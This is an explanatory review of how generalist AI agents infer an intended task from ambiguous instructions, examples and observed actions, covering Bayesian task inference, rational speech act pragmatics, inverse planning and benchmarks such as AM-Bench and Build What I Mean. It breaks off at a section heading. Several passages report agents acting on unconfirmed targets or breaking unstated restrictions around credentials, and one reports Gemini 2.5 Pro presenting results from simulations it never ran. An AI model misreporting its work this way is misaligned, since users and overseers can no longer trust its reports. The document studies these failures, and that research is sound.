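# How generalist agents infer the intended task from ambiguous instructions, examples and observations

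## What does an agent have to go on when its task is not fully specified?

A generalist agent is a single model that can perform many different tasks and uses its context to select among them. The context is everything the model can condition on at run time: the instruction, any examples, actions it has watched someone take, the scene (such as a camera image or a folder of files) and its earlier exchanges with the user. People rarely spell out a request in full. They skip what seems obvious to them, or use a phrase that fits two things equally well, and the agent has to infer which task they meant. If it pursues a different task, it has misidentified the goal. OpenAI (2025) lists this risk in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI treats execution errors separately,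 since an assistant can understand a task and still carry it out badly.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind network of about 1.2 billion parameters trained on 604 tasks. With one set of weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. One difficulty in training was that many tasks within one domain shared the same body, observation format and set of possible actions, so nothing in the input showed which task was under way. For example, the robot arm worked with a red, a green and a blue block, and a picture of the three blocks fits both "stack red on blue" and "stack blue on green".

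Reed and colleagues used prompts, rather than a code number for each task, to indicate which task Gato should perform. They began 25% of the training sequences with part of another episode that the same source agent had produced on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, which often shows the goal achieved, and the other half came from random points in the episode. At test time, they prompted Gato with a successful demonstration. Code numbers would have been an easy way to identify each task directly, but with a demonstration Gato has to infer the task.

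This helped Gato choose among tasks it already knew. Its context window held only 1,024 tokens (small units of input), too few for an informative demonstration of an unfamiliar task, so for new tasks Reed and colleagues adjusted its weights instead. All of Gato's robot data showed a red object being placed on a blue one. To teach it to place the blue object on a green one, they recorded 500 demonstrations and fine-tuned the model on them. The arm then succeeded 60% of the time.

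### Ambiguous tasks, ambiguous inputs, missing information

The three blocks are a case of task ambiguity, meaning that more than one task is consistent with the context. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the AmbiBench benchmark, distinguishes this from an ambiguous input to a clear task. Its example of an ambiguous input is the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", where the task is to work out whom "her" refers to. An agent given that task knows what to do but lacks the facts to do it, so "it could be either" is a good answer, whereas under task ambiguity the agent doesn't yet know what would count as a good answer.

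A request is underspecified when it leaves out something the agent needs to do the task as intended. Underspecification overlaps a good deal with ambiguity, because a request with a gap usually fits several tasks, but the two can affect agents differently. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 computer tasks so that the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or absent. One task originally asked for a precise count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal named the file but no deliverable. The study tested five 2026 models, each in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and executes its tool calls). Across these combinations, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full information, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing one.

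The drop from 25.0% to 12.5% is hard to interpret because nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was scored as a failure. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had then performed as it did with full information, success would have been 31.6% for ambiguous goals and 36.6% for missing ones, which reverses the order. This is plausibly because an agent notices a missing goal more easily than a vague one it can interpret for itself.

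Papers define "ambiguous" and "underspecified" differently. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats them as alternatives. A semantically ambiguous request has several valid readings, each leading to a complete answer, while an underspecified one can't be solved until someone supplies the missing information. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a property of the relation between a request and its context. Under this second definition, a vague sentence isn't underspecified if the workspace contains only one thing it could mean. Rates of "ambiguity" from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines the term.

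### What each part of the context can settle

An instruction is the most direct evidence of what someone wants, but its literal content is a poor guide to how much they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, gives two examples that an agent could not handle with one fixed degree of literalness. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several words, so offering only one would be too literal. If a user asks for better flow in an essay, they probably don't want new content, so making substantive changes would interpret the request too liberally.

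Examples are good at conveying things that are tedious to describe, but any finite set of them fits many rules. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, imagine a learner who hears that "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess what else is. One learner, thinking of the number line, offers "3,4 -> 5". Another prefers strings that share characters with the original and offers "3,4 -> 3". Addition would also fit, and would give 7. A second example such as "5,6 -> 7" would rule out addition, which "1,2 -> 3" could not do however many times it was repeated. The learner's inductive biases, the factors that lead it to favour some solutions over others, determine which of the remaining rules it chooses.

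Observed actions can also fit more than one goal. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a flight-booking task in which an assistant watches a user pick one of three flights in each of five rounds. The user weighs departure time, duration, stops and price, but the assistant never sees the weights. A user who picks a cheap direct flight may care about the price or may just hate changing planes. To tell which, the assistant needs to see further choices in which the direct flights cost more than the ones with stops.

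An agent's surroundings mostly show it which objects the user could have meant. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports tests of coding agents on instructions for running and maintaining software. The tests varied vagueness about the intent separately from vagueness about the target. Agents could recover from a vaguely worded intent when the user could have meant only one target. They could not recover from a missing target, and instead acted on a plausible object from their surroundings without confirming that it was the right one. So when there are several possible targets, inspecting the surroundings more carefully won't tell the agent which one the user meant.

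An agent can use earlier interactions to learn preferences that stay constant. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes an agent that carries its estimate of a user's flight preferences from one booking to the next and applies it to sets of flights it has not seen before. This works for a lasting preference, such as a dislike of early departures, but not for a one-time need, such as getting to a wedding.

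Some of what an agent needs is not in the instructions, examples or observations. Askell and colleagues mention standards a user might not bring up even if asked to spell out their goals, such as keeping to the programming language the project already uses. Huang and colleagues removed restrictions from the task description but still scored agents against them. Agents completed 77.5% of those runs, about the same share as with full information, and every completed run broke a restriction. This scoring is harsh, since the agents could not see the restrictions. But some of the hidden restrictions concerned access to credentials, and a cautious coworker might have left those credentials alone without being told. An agent can do the same only if it starts with some idea of what people usually want.

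### Bayes' rule over tasks

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such starting expectations with the evidence in the context:

P(task | context) = P(context | task) × P(task) ÷ the sum of P(context | t) × P(t) over all candidate tasks t

The prior, P(task), is how probable the task is before the agent sees the context. The likelihood, P(context | task), is how probable the context would be if that task were the intended one. Multiplying the two and dividing by the sum of these products over all candidate tasks gives the posterior, P(task | context). The division only makes the posteriors add up to 1.

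Suppose a programmer tells an agent to "delete the old branch". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and this project has three that the programmer might mean.

| Candidate | Prior | Chance of this wording | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finished and merged months ago | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| B: an abandoned experiment | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| C: a branch named "legacy", still in use | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

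The products add up to 0.54, and dividing each by 0.54 gives the last column. Each entry in the middle column is the probability that the programmer would use these words if they meant that branch, so the column does not have to add up to 1. The probability is low for C, since most people would just say "legacy". The wording is twice as probable under A as under B, so it raises the odds of A over B from 5:3 to 10:3.

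When more evidence arrives, the agent uses the posterior as its new prior and multiplies it by the likelihood of the new evidence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) write these repeated updates as a single prior times one likelihood for each observation, assuming the observations are independent given the hypothesis.

### Four ways to delete the wrong branch

An agent can do this arithmetic flawlessly and still go wrong.

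The agent's prior may be wrong. Suppose this programmer is tidying up after failed experiments, and the right priors are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With the same likelihoods, the probability of B is then 0.62, but the agent still uses a prior of 0.5 for A and deletes A. *ClarEval* (2026) describes what looks like this error in coding agents that take "clean up" to mean dropna, a command that removes records with missing values. When the agents had a single turn, their most common failure was writing code based on a high-probability assumption without mentioning it.

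The likelihood may also be wrong, because the agent misjudges how this person talks. If everyone on the team calls the legacy branch "the old branch", the probability of the wording might be 0.2 under A, 0.4 under B and 0.9 under C. With the original priors, the posterior probabilities are then 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, so C is the best guess. Nobody can tell from one request whether the prior or the likelihood is wrong, because the result depends only on their product. Over many requests, good evidence gradually outweighs a bad prior, as long as the prior gave the right task some chance, but a wrong likelihood introduces a new error each time the agent applies it.

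A missing candidate is harder for the agent to notice. Perhaps the programmer wants to remove the copy of a branch on the shared server and keep the local one, and the agent never considered that. The posteriors over A, B and C still add up to 1, so A's 0.74 looks just as reliable. If the overlooked task D is given a prior of 0.3, the other priors shrink in proportion, and the wording has a probability of 0.9 under D, then A falls to 0.43 and D gets 0.42. A task left off the list has a prior of zero, so no later evidence can raise its probability. Real agents can't list every possible task. When Filbry and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions over all existing animals, they had to keep a shortlist and revise it every round, which they acknowledge departs from strict Bayesian updating.

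Finally, an agent can make a bad decision even when its posterior is sound. If the posterior probability of A is 0.74, deleting A is a mistake about 26% of the time. If asking the programmer reliably gets the right answer, the agent should ask when a wrong deletion would be more than about four times as bad as bothering the programmer with a question. Below that threshold, it should delete A without asking. It will then sometimes delete the wrong branch even though it reasoned well, so a single wrong outcome is weak evidence of a wrong inference.

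Some evidence suggests that models have trouble at this last step. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, mostly from 2024 or earlier, questions with several possible readings. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time. But when the task was to answer the questions, even the model that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases. The recognition rates may somewhat overstate the models' ability to detect ambiguity, because most of them also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. Newer agents ask more often, though still not very often. In the runs with gaps that Huang and colleagues studied, agents asked for clarification in roughly one run in ten under three of the four harnesses, and in about one in four under the fourth.

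Tsvilodub and colleagues recovered a small model's beliefs about the user from its internal activations. The model, already fine-tuned on users' true choices, came from earlier work by Linlu Qiu and colleagues. When Tsvilodub and colleagues fed these beliefs into an explicit Bayesian decision procedure, they found that the beliefs contained more information than the model had used in its own recommendations.

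When we see only an agent's behavior, it is easy to confuse failing to think of another framing of the task with thinking of one and deciding not to ask. *Ambig-DS* (2026) reports that data-science agents told to ask sparingly often chose a default framing of an ambiguous task and continued without asking. Either error could produce this behavior.

### Do networks follow the rule?

Nothing above implies that a neural network contains a table of priors. Griffiths and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule can play two roles. It can specify the best solution to an inference problem, given a set of inductive biases, or it can be a hypothesis about the steps a mind or machine takes to get there. Behaviour that matches the rule doesn't establish the hypothesis, since a different mechanism might approximate the same answers. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist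 models* (2026) says that Bayesian cognitive scientists usually work out the ideal solution and then compare human behaviour with it. The rule is best used as a standard of comparison for agents too, and how close a given network comes to it is an empirical question.

Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models could infer a protein's class from measurements, using eight invented classes and stating the prior and the exact probabilities of every measurement in the prompt. Models that answered without writing out their reasoning drifted far from the correct posterior after a few measurements. On average, they gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning enabled, recent models computed the posterior almost exactly. In a harder version with no closed-form solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted the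 problem correctly but reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

That is good evidence that current models can multiply a prior by likelihoods. It is weaker evidence that they can work out which branch the programmer means, because the protein prompts supplied both the prior and the likelihoods, and "delete the old branch" includes neither. The agent itself has to estimate how likely a person is to use those words for each possible meaning.

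## How can a listener recover more than the words say?

An agent can estimate how likely a person is to choose certain words for a given meaning if it assumes that the person wants to be understood. The philosopher Paul Grice built a theory of conversation on this assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, Grice observed that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree. Under his Cooperative Principle, speakers should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. The principle includes more specific maxims in four categories. The maxims of Quantity require speakers to be as informative as necessary and no more, while the others concern truthfulness, relevance and clarity.

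A listener who expects people to follow these maxims can work out what a speaker leaves unsaid. Suppose someone asks whether the children are asleep, and a parent answers "the youngest is". The answer would be literally true if all of them were asleep, but then the parent would have just said yes, so at least one of the others is probably awake. Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words by assuming that the speaker chose them to be understood.

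Grice's maxims don't specify how likely an inference is to be correct, and later theorists disagree about the maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature (Grice's word for what a speaker implies without saying it) describes neo-Gricean theories that modify his principles and relevance theories that replace them with a principle of communicative efficiency.

### The rational speech act model

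Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the rational speech act (RSA) model in 2012. It turns the idea of a cooperative speaker into a calculation, which *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) sets out in three steps:

Literal listener: L0(m | u) ∝ P(m) if the utterance u is true of the meaning m, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: S1(u | m) ∝ L0(m | u)^α

Pragmatic listener: L1(m | u) ∝ S1(u | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the prior probability of the meaning, and ∝ means "is proportional to", so the values on the right must be scaled to add up to 1. The literal listener rules out meanings that would make the words false and weights the rest by their prior probabilities. The speaker considers how a literal listener would interpret each possible utterance and favours those that would convey the intended meaning. The rationality parameter α sets the strength of this preference. Some versions also subtract a penalty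 for long or awkward wordings. The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule, using the speaker's choice probabilities as the likelihood.

Suppose there are three objects on a table: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants the listener to pick one of them and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All three objects are equally likely. On hearing "blue", a literal listener gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each. At α = 1, the speaker chooses words with these probabilities:

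| Intended object | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Green square | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The word "circle" applies only to the blue circle, so a speaker who means that object says "circle" twice as often as "blue". No word applies only to the blue square, and a speaker who means it says "blue" half the time. On hearing "blue", the pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.33) = 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. At α = 4, a speaker who means the circle says "blue" only one time in 17, and the probability of the square rises to about 0.89. As α approaches 0, the speaker's choice among true words becomes random and the probability returns to 0.5.

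By the same reasoning, "delete the old branch" probably did not refer to the legacy branch, because a programmer who meant that branch could have used a clearer word.

### Examples as a choice

People who explain a task with examples choose them from many possibilities, so a listener can also learn from the examples they didn't give. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) illustrates this with software that infers text patterns from sample strings. The string 01 fits both "zeros followed by exactly one 1" and "zeros followed by any number of 1s", and a literal listener has no reason to prefer either. But someone who wanted to allow any number of 1s might well have shown a string with no 1s, so a pragmatic listener prefers the stricter pattern.

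Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, worked through a game small enough to calculate by hand. The listener has to identify an unbroken line segment in a row of four cells. If the user shows that the two middle cells are filled, the segment could be just those two cells, the first three, the last three, or the whole row. The literal listener gives each of the four a probability of 0.25. The pragmatic listener gives the two-cell segment 0.31 and the whole row only 0.19, because a user with a longer segment in mind could have given better examples, such as a filled cell at the end of the row.

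This small shift had a substantial effect in a larger game. Pu and colleagues asked 48 people to make two robots reproduce patterns on a seven-by-seven grid by placing symbols one at a time. Both robots chose among 17,976 programs and displayed their best guess after each symbol. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic robot easier to work with. Some said they only had to show it the corners, whereas the literal robot also needed markers outside the pattern to learn where the pattern ended.

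A well-chosen prior can give a literal listener much of the benefit of pragmatic reasoning. When a simulated speaker supplied the symbols, the pragmatic listener needed 3.34 symbols on average, compared with 3.8 for a literal listener with a hand-made preference for sparse patterns. The pragmatic listener has the advantage that nobody has to design such a preference for each new domain.

Exact RSA calculations compare every program with every set of examples the user might have given, which isn't feasible in a realistic programming language. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) instead applies RSA to small random samples and trains a network on the informative examples this produces. In a test with 11 people, who could give up to ten examples per pattern, this network identified 66.1% of the patterns, compared with 43.4% for a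 network trained on random examples. In one case, the user wanted a 4 followed by at least two As and gave a string with a long run of As. The network trained on random examples guessed "one or more As". The network trained on informative examples guessed correctly, consistent with the reasoning that a user who wanted to allow a single A would have shown one.

Instructions in ordinary language are harder still, because people can word a request in endless ways. Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, had a language model generate the alternatives. The model writes ten candidate programs for an instruction, then describes each one as a user who wanted exactly that program might. The method compares the candidates in pairs and favours a program when the original instruction points to it more clearly than the other program's description does.

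Cao and colleagues also tried applying the RSA equations directly to the ten programs and their descriptions, but this worked less well. Many of the descriptions are paraphrases of one another. Since the speaker's probabilities have to add up to 1, every extra paraphrase takes some probability away from the original instruction. Comparing the programs in pairs reduces this problem.

The pairwise method was the most accurate in 10 of 12 combinations of four open-weight models from 2024 and three coding benchmarks. With this method, Llama-3-70B picked a correct program for 60.4% of HumanEval+ problems, compared with 52.2% when it picked the program to which it assigned the highest probability given the instruction. The benchmarks check whether programs work, so some of the gain may come from rejecting faulty programs rather than from understanding users better. The method is also slower. In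 one setting it took 3.16 seconds per problem, compared with 0.22 seconds for picking the most probable program.

### Language models as listeners and speakers

Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that Gricean theories rest on human-specific assumptions that suit predictive systems badly, and that RSA fits them better because it treats communication as optimisation. But when a person instructs an agent, the speaker is still human, so Grice's assumptions about speakers apply as well as they ever did. Researchers can test whether the agent makes the corresponding inferences.

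*On the Same Wavelength?* reports a test with a party game in which the speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue for listeners to guess the number from. When the target was 70 on that scale, the clue was "early winter", and people guessed 76 on average. As listeners, the strongest models, all from early 2025 or before, were nearly as accurate as people, and explicit RSA calculations didn't improve their accuracy significantly. But the models' guesses varied less than people's, so they may underestimate how many ways a clue can be interpreted. As speakers, the models gave significantly better clues with RSA than when they answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

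One possible explanation is that a language model isn't a literal listener. It learned from text whose writers expected readers to fill in what they left out, so its first interpretation of a clue would already include some pragmatic inference, and RSA would have little to add. Choosing a good clue requires comparing how a listener would interpret several candidates, which a model may not do if it writes only one.

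In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) used the same items to compare how models judge sentences and how they produce them. One test covered choices like "the sun" rather than "a sun", because "a sun" wrongly suggests that there are several. Many open-weight models judged such sentences more accurately than they completed them, with a gap of 56 percentage points for Qwen-3-14B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, always chose the right word when completing sentences but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges.

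How well a model judged a sentence was also a poor guide to how well it completed the same sentence. GPT-4o correctly completed 64% of the sentences it had judged correctly and all of those it had misjudged. These results bear only indirectly on instructions, because an agent that can tell whether a sentence is appropriate may still fail to work out what a user meant by it.

Teaching also tests how models reason about the other party, because a good teacher must work out what the learner doesn't know. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models the path a hypothetical learner had taken through a network of connections with rewards. The models could reveal one connection to help the learner find a better path. Most models' choices were better explained by a Bayes-optimal teacher, which infers which connections the learner is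 missing, than by simpler rules such as going by the rewards alone. But prompts that guided the models through this inference didn't reliably improve their later teaching.

### When the speaker doesn't fit the model

A pragmatic listener can go wrong if it misjudges the speaker. In the game with three objects, suppose the listener assumes α = 4 but the speaker is careless and picks any true word at random. The listener is then 89% confident that "blue" means the square, but is right half the time. If it allows for an even chance that the speaker is careless, its confidence drops to 64%, which is closer to its actual accuracy.

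A speaker's carelessness weakens the evidence, but a difference in vocabulary can reverse it. Suppose the speaker doesn't know the word "circle". They can then indicate the blue circle only by saying "blue", but can indicate the blue square by saying either "blue" or "square". A listener who knows this should assign the blue circle a probability of 0.67 on hearing "blue". A listener who doesn't know it will favour the blue square, and a higher α will make that listener more confident in the wrong answer.

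The speaker may also be wrong about what the listener expects. Suppose both know that the circle is twice as likely to be the target as either of the squares. The equations then make "blue" equally probable for both blue objects, whatever α is, so the listener should go by the prior and choose the circle. But if the speaker thinks that the listener considers all three objects equally likely, the speaker will choose words as in the original game. At α = 4, the listener should then choose the blue square, which has a 0.81 probability of being the target. The listener therefore needs to know both the right prior and what the speaker thinks the listener's prior is.

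Listeners can apply pragmatic inference to actions too, as cooperative language-guided inverse planning does when it combines a person's instructions with their behaviour. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, someone who is simply going somewhere is equally likely to take either route, but someone who wants to teach the robot will walk on the grass to show that it's fine. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 67% confident that the grass is off limits if it assumes the person is simply going somewhere, and certain if it assumes the person is teaching.

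Milli and Dragan proved that it is safer for a robot to expect ordinary behaviour when it doesn't know whether a person is teaching it. The proof applies to any task in which person and robot share the same payoff. A robot that responds optimally to ordinary behaviour does at least as well with an ordinary person as any other robot would. If the person teaches this robot instead, the result is no worse, assuming that teaching is never worse than not teaching. So a robot that expects ordinary behaviour but meets a teacher does at least as well as one that expects teaching but meets an ordinary person.

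They also tested this on demonstrations by 60 people, who moved across a grid where some tile colours were dangerous. Even when people knew that a learner would see their demonstration, the robot that expected ordinary behaviour inferred the dangerous colours slightly more accurately than the robot that expected teaching, although the difference wasn't significant. This may be partly because people varied, as the teaching model described only 70% of these participants better than the ordinary model did. But in simulations, this variation reduced the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching only to 90%, which would still have kept it ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

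This seems to conflict with Pu and colleagues' study of grid patterns, in which the pragmatic robot did better. But their participants saw the robot's guess after every symbol, so they could learn how it interpreted their symbols and adjust. The people who gave demonstrations had no such feedback.

Instead, the listener can adjust to the speaker. In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) simulated a learner with a red block, a plain blue block and a striped blue block. The teacher could mention only one feature of each block, and some teachers preferred colours while others preferred textures. A literal learner kept misunderstanding its teacher at a constant rate. A learner that revised its expectations about wording after each misunderstanding, in effect correcting its likelihoods for that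 particular teacher, made fewer and fewer errors.

### Build What I Mean

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn how far to trust a particular speaker. In their benchmark, Build What I Mean, a model places coloured blocks on a grid for two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each speaker gives 20 instructions in a row. Eight are complete, and 12 leave out either a colour or a number of blocks. For example, the speaker might ask for a stack of three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" to the left of it.

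The usual inference is that the missing colour or height matches the structure just built. This is always correct for Pia, but in only 4 of the 12 cases for Lisa. After every build, the model learns what the speaker wanted.

The model gains 10 points for a correct build and loses 10 for a wrong one. It can also give up 5 points to ask one question per instruction, which always gets a correct answer. A guess that is right with probability p earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. Asking and then building correctly earns 5 points, so guessing is better only if p is above 0.75. Since p is 1 for Pia and about 0.33 for Lisa, an ideal player learns to question only Lisa.

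A sensible player would need only a few questions to learn that Pia is reliable. If it starts by treating every rate of reliability as equally likely, after n answers that all confirm the usual inference, the probability that the inference will hold next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). This reaches 0.75 after two answers and 0.8 after three, at which point the player should stop asking.

Bila and colleagues also ran a version without questions, in which the models rated their confidence in each build from 1 to 4. The table first shows how much lower the ratings for incomplete instructions were with Lisa than with Pia, then gives results from the version with questions. Question counts are averages per game.

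| Model | Drop in confidence with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

The three models, all from 2025, made the usual inference without any prompting. In the version with ratings, they followed it for 89–98% of Pia's incomplete instructions. Their confidence in complete instructions was equally high for both speakers, so they treated the inference from Lisa's incomplete instructions as unreliable, but not her words in general.

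This distrust had little effect on their questions. GPT-5.1 lost the most confidence with Lisa, yet asked her nothing. Gemini asked about almost every incomplete instruction from both speakers, although Pia's answers kept confirming what it would have guessed. Claude asked Lisa one more question per game than Pia, but this may be chance. The models asked 168 questions in total, over only four games each.

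Gemini's approach was less successful than its accuracy alone suggests. Over 40 instructions, the figures in the table correspond to about 225 points for Claude, 184 for GPT-5.1 and 166 for Gemini. Gemini gained about 100 points over GPT-5.1 by building more accurately, but lost almost 120 by asking questions. A flawless builder who asked about all of Lisa's incomplete instructions and none of Pia's would score 340.

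The models may have misidentified what was wrong with Lisa. When Bila and colleagues asked them to compare the speakers after the version with ratings, the models described Lisa as leaving out more information, although both speakers left out the same amount. If the speakers differed only in how often they left things out, an omission by Pia would be as risky as one by Lisa, and it would make sense to ask about both.

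In an earlier study, people who did the version with ratings showed a larger drop in confidence with Lisa than any of the models did. Half of them also typed at least one question. The 40 who did asked questions about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. They distinguished between the speakers more clearly than the models did, but they too were far from questioning only Lisa. The comparison is loose because people lost no points for asking and received no answers.

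## How do a person's actions reveal the goal?

People tend to do what brings a goal closer, so their actions carry information about their goals even though most actions, unlike words, aren't meant to communicate. Inverse planning infers a person's goal by finding which goal would make the observed actions sensible.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested this idea on people in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, using a framework that built on their earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). A planner starts with a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it with little effort. In inverse planning, an observer reasons from the actions back to the goal, by working out how someone would probably act under each possible goal and then applying Bayes' rule to find which goals fit what the person did.

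People don't always take the most efficient route, so the observer has to allow for some mistakes. Baker and colleagues did this with a Boltzmann policy:

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions

The cost of an action includes the remaining cost of reaching the goal afterwards. The probability of an action falls exponentially as its cost rises, at a rate set by β, the person's assumed rationality. At β = 0 they act at random, and at high values they nearly always choose the action with the lowest cost.

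Suppose a person has two equally likely goals, A and B. A step left costs 3 if the goal is A and 5 if it is B, and a step right costs 5 if the goal is A and 3 if it is B. With β = 1, someone pursuing A steps left with probability e⁻³ ÷ (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.88, while someone pursuing B does so with probability 0.12. After one step left, the probability that the goal is A is therefore 0.88. If the costs are the same at the next step, a second step left raises that probability to 0.98.

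With β = 0.5, the figures are only 0.73 and 0.88. Two steps by this less reliable person provide as much evidence as one step by the other, so the conclusion depends on how rational the observer assumes the person to be.

### Watching a dot in a maze

In one of Baker and colleagues' experiments, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, viewers thought it was less likely to be heading for a goal that had a shorter path through the gap.

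Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with several models. An inverse planning model in which the dot could change its goal matched the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.97. A model with one fixed goal reached only 0.82, because every detour had to count as a mistake. The fixed-goal model fitted the ratings best at β = 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal model, so the same movements counted as much less rational when the model allowed fewer kinds of goal.

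In the two-goal example with β = 1, a step left followed by a step right has a probability of about 0.1 if the goal stayed the same, but 0.78 if it changed from A to B in between. The observer still has to weigh this against how rarely people change their goals.

A much simpler rule, that the dot is probably heading for whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. It failed mainly in a small set of trials where the latest movement fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path favoured one of them. In some of these, people rated the favoured goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the rule made them about equally likely. These trials are the main evidence in this experiment that people consider the whole path.

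*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports a similar test with coloured blocks. Sixty people saw someone's first move and judged which of two final arrangements the person wanted, or saw the final arrangement and judged which first move the person had made. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with their judgments, significantly better than any alternative tested. In both studies, a high correlation means that a model's predictions match the judgments of human observers, who may be wrong about the goal.

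### Combining actions with instructions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from both actions and words. In its main test, a grid game, a person wants one of four gems. Locked doors block access to many of them, and each door needs a key of the same colour. The person makes some moves and then says something like "Can you pass me the red key?" even though there are three red keys.

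CLIPS begins with a list of possible goals, all equally likely. For each goal, it computes a joint plan of what the person would do and what they would expect the assistant to do. The plan follows a Boltzmann policy. CLIPS considers 33 values of β between 0.125 and 32 and gives more weight to those that explain the person's actions better.

To work out what the person might say under each plan, CLIPS then simulates the plan some steps ahead and picks out the actions people are likely to mention, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. It combines up to three of these into a short formal command. A language model, prompted with examples of commands and matching requests, estimates how likely the person's words would be as an expression of each command. The likelihood of the instruction is the sum of these probabilities, each weighted by how likely the command is under the plan. This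 speaker is simpler than the one in the RSA model, since it chooses at random among the actions worth mentioning, without considering how a listener would interpret each choice.

CLIPS then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal, using both the person's words and actions as evidence. If the person has been walking towards a door that only one of the red keys could help them reach, "the red key" probably means that one.

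Finally, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. For each possible action, it estimates the remaining cost of reaching each goal and averages these estimates, weighted by the goals' probabilities. It can therefore help without settling on one goal. In one problem, the person asks for a red door to be unlocked, and there are two red doors. CLIPS unlocks the one that gives access to both the blue and the green gem, which helps whether the person wants the blue gem or the green one.

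### The assistant's own actions are not evidence

Tan and colleagues show that the assistant should not count its own actions as evidence of the person's goal, even though the joint plan includes them. Suppose that under goal A the person expects the assistant to fetch a key, and under goal B they don't need any help. The assistant doesn't yet know which goal the person has, so it waits. If it treats its own waiting as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person probably doesn't need help, and keep waiting.

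In the earlier example, an action is 0.88 likely under one goal and 0.12 under the other. With those probabilities, three turns of waiting would raise the probability of B from 0.5 to more than 0.99, even if the person did nothing in that time.

The assistant's waiting is not evidence of the person's goal, because the assistant chose to wait for its own reasons and the goal didn't cause that choice. Tan and colleagues express this with the do-operator, a notation from the theory of causality that marks an action as an intervention from outside the model. CLIPS updates its beliefs about the goal from the person's actions but not from its own. An outside observer who watched the pair cooperate could reasonably use both sets of actions as evidence.

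### How well CLIPS worked

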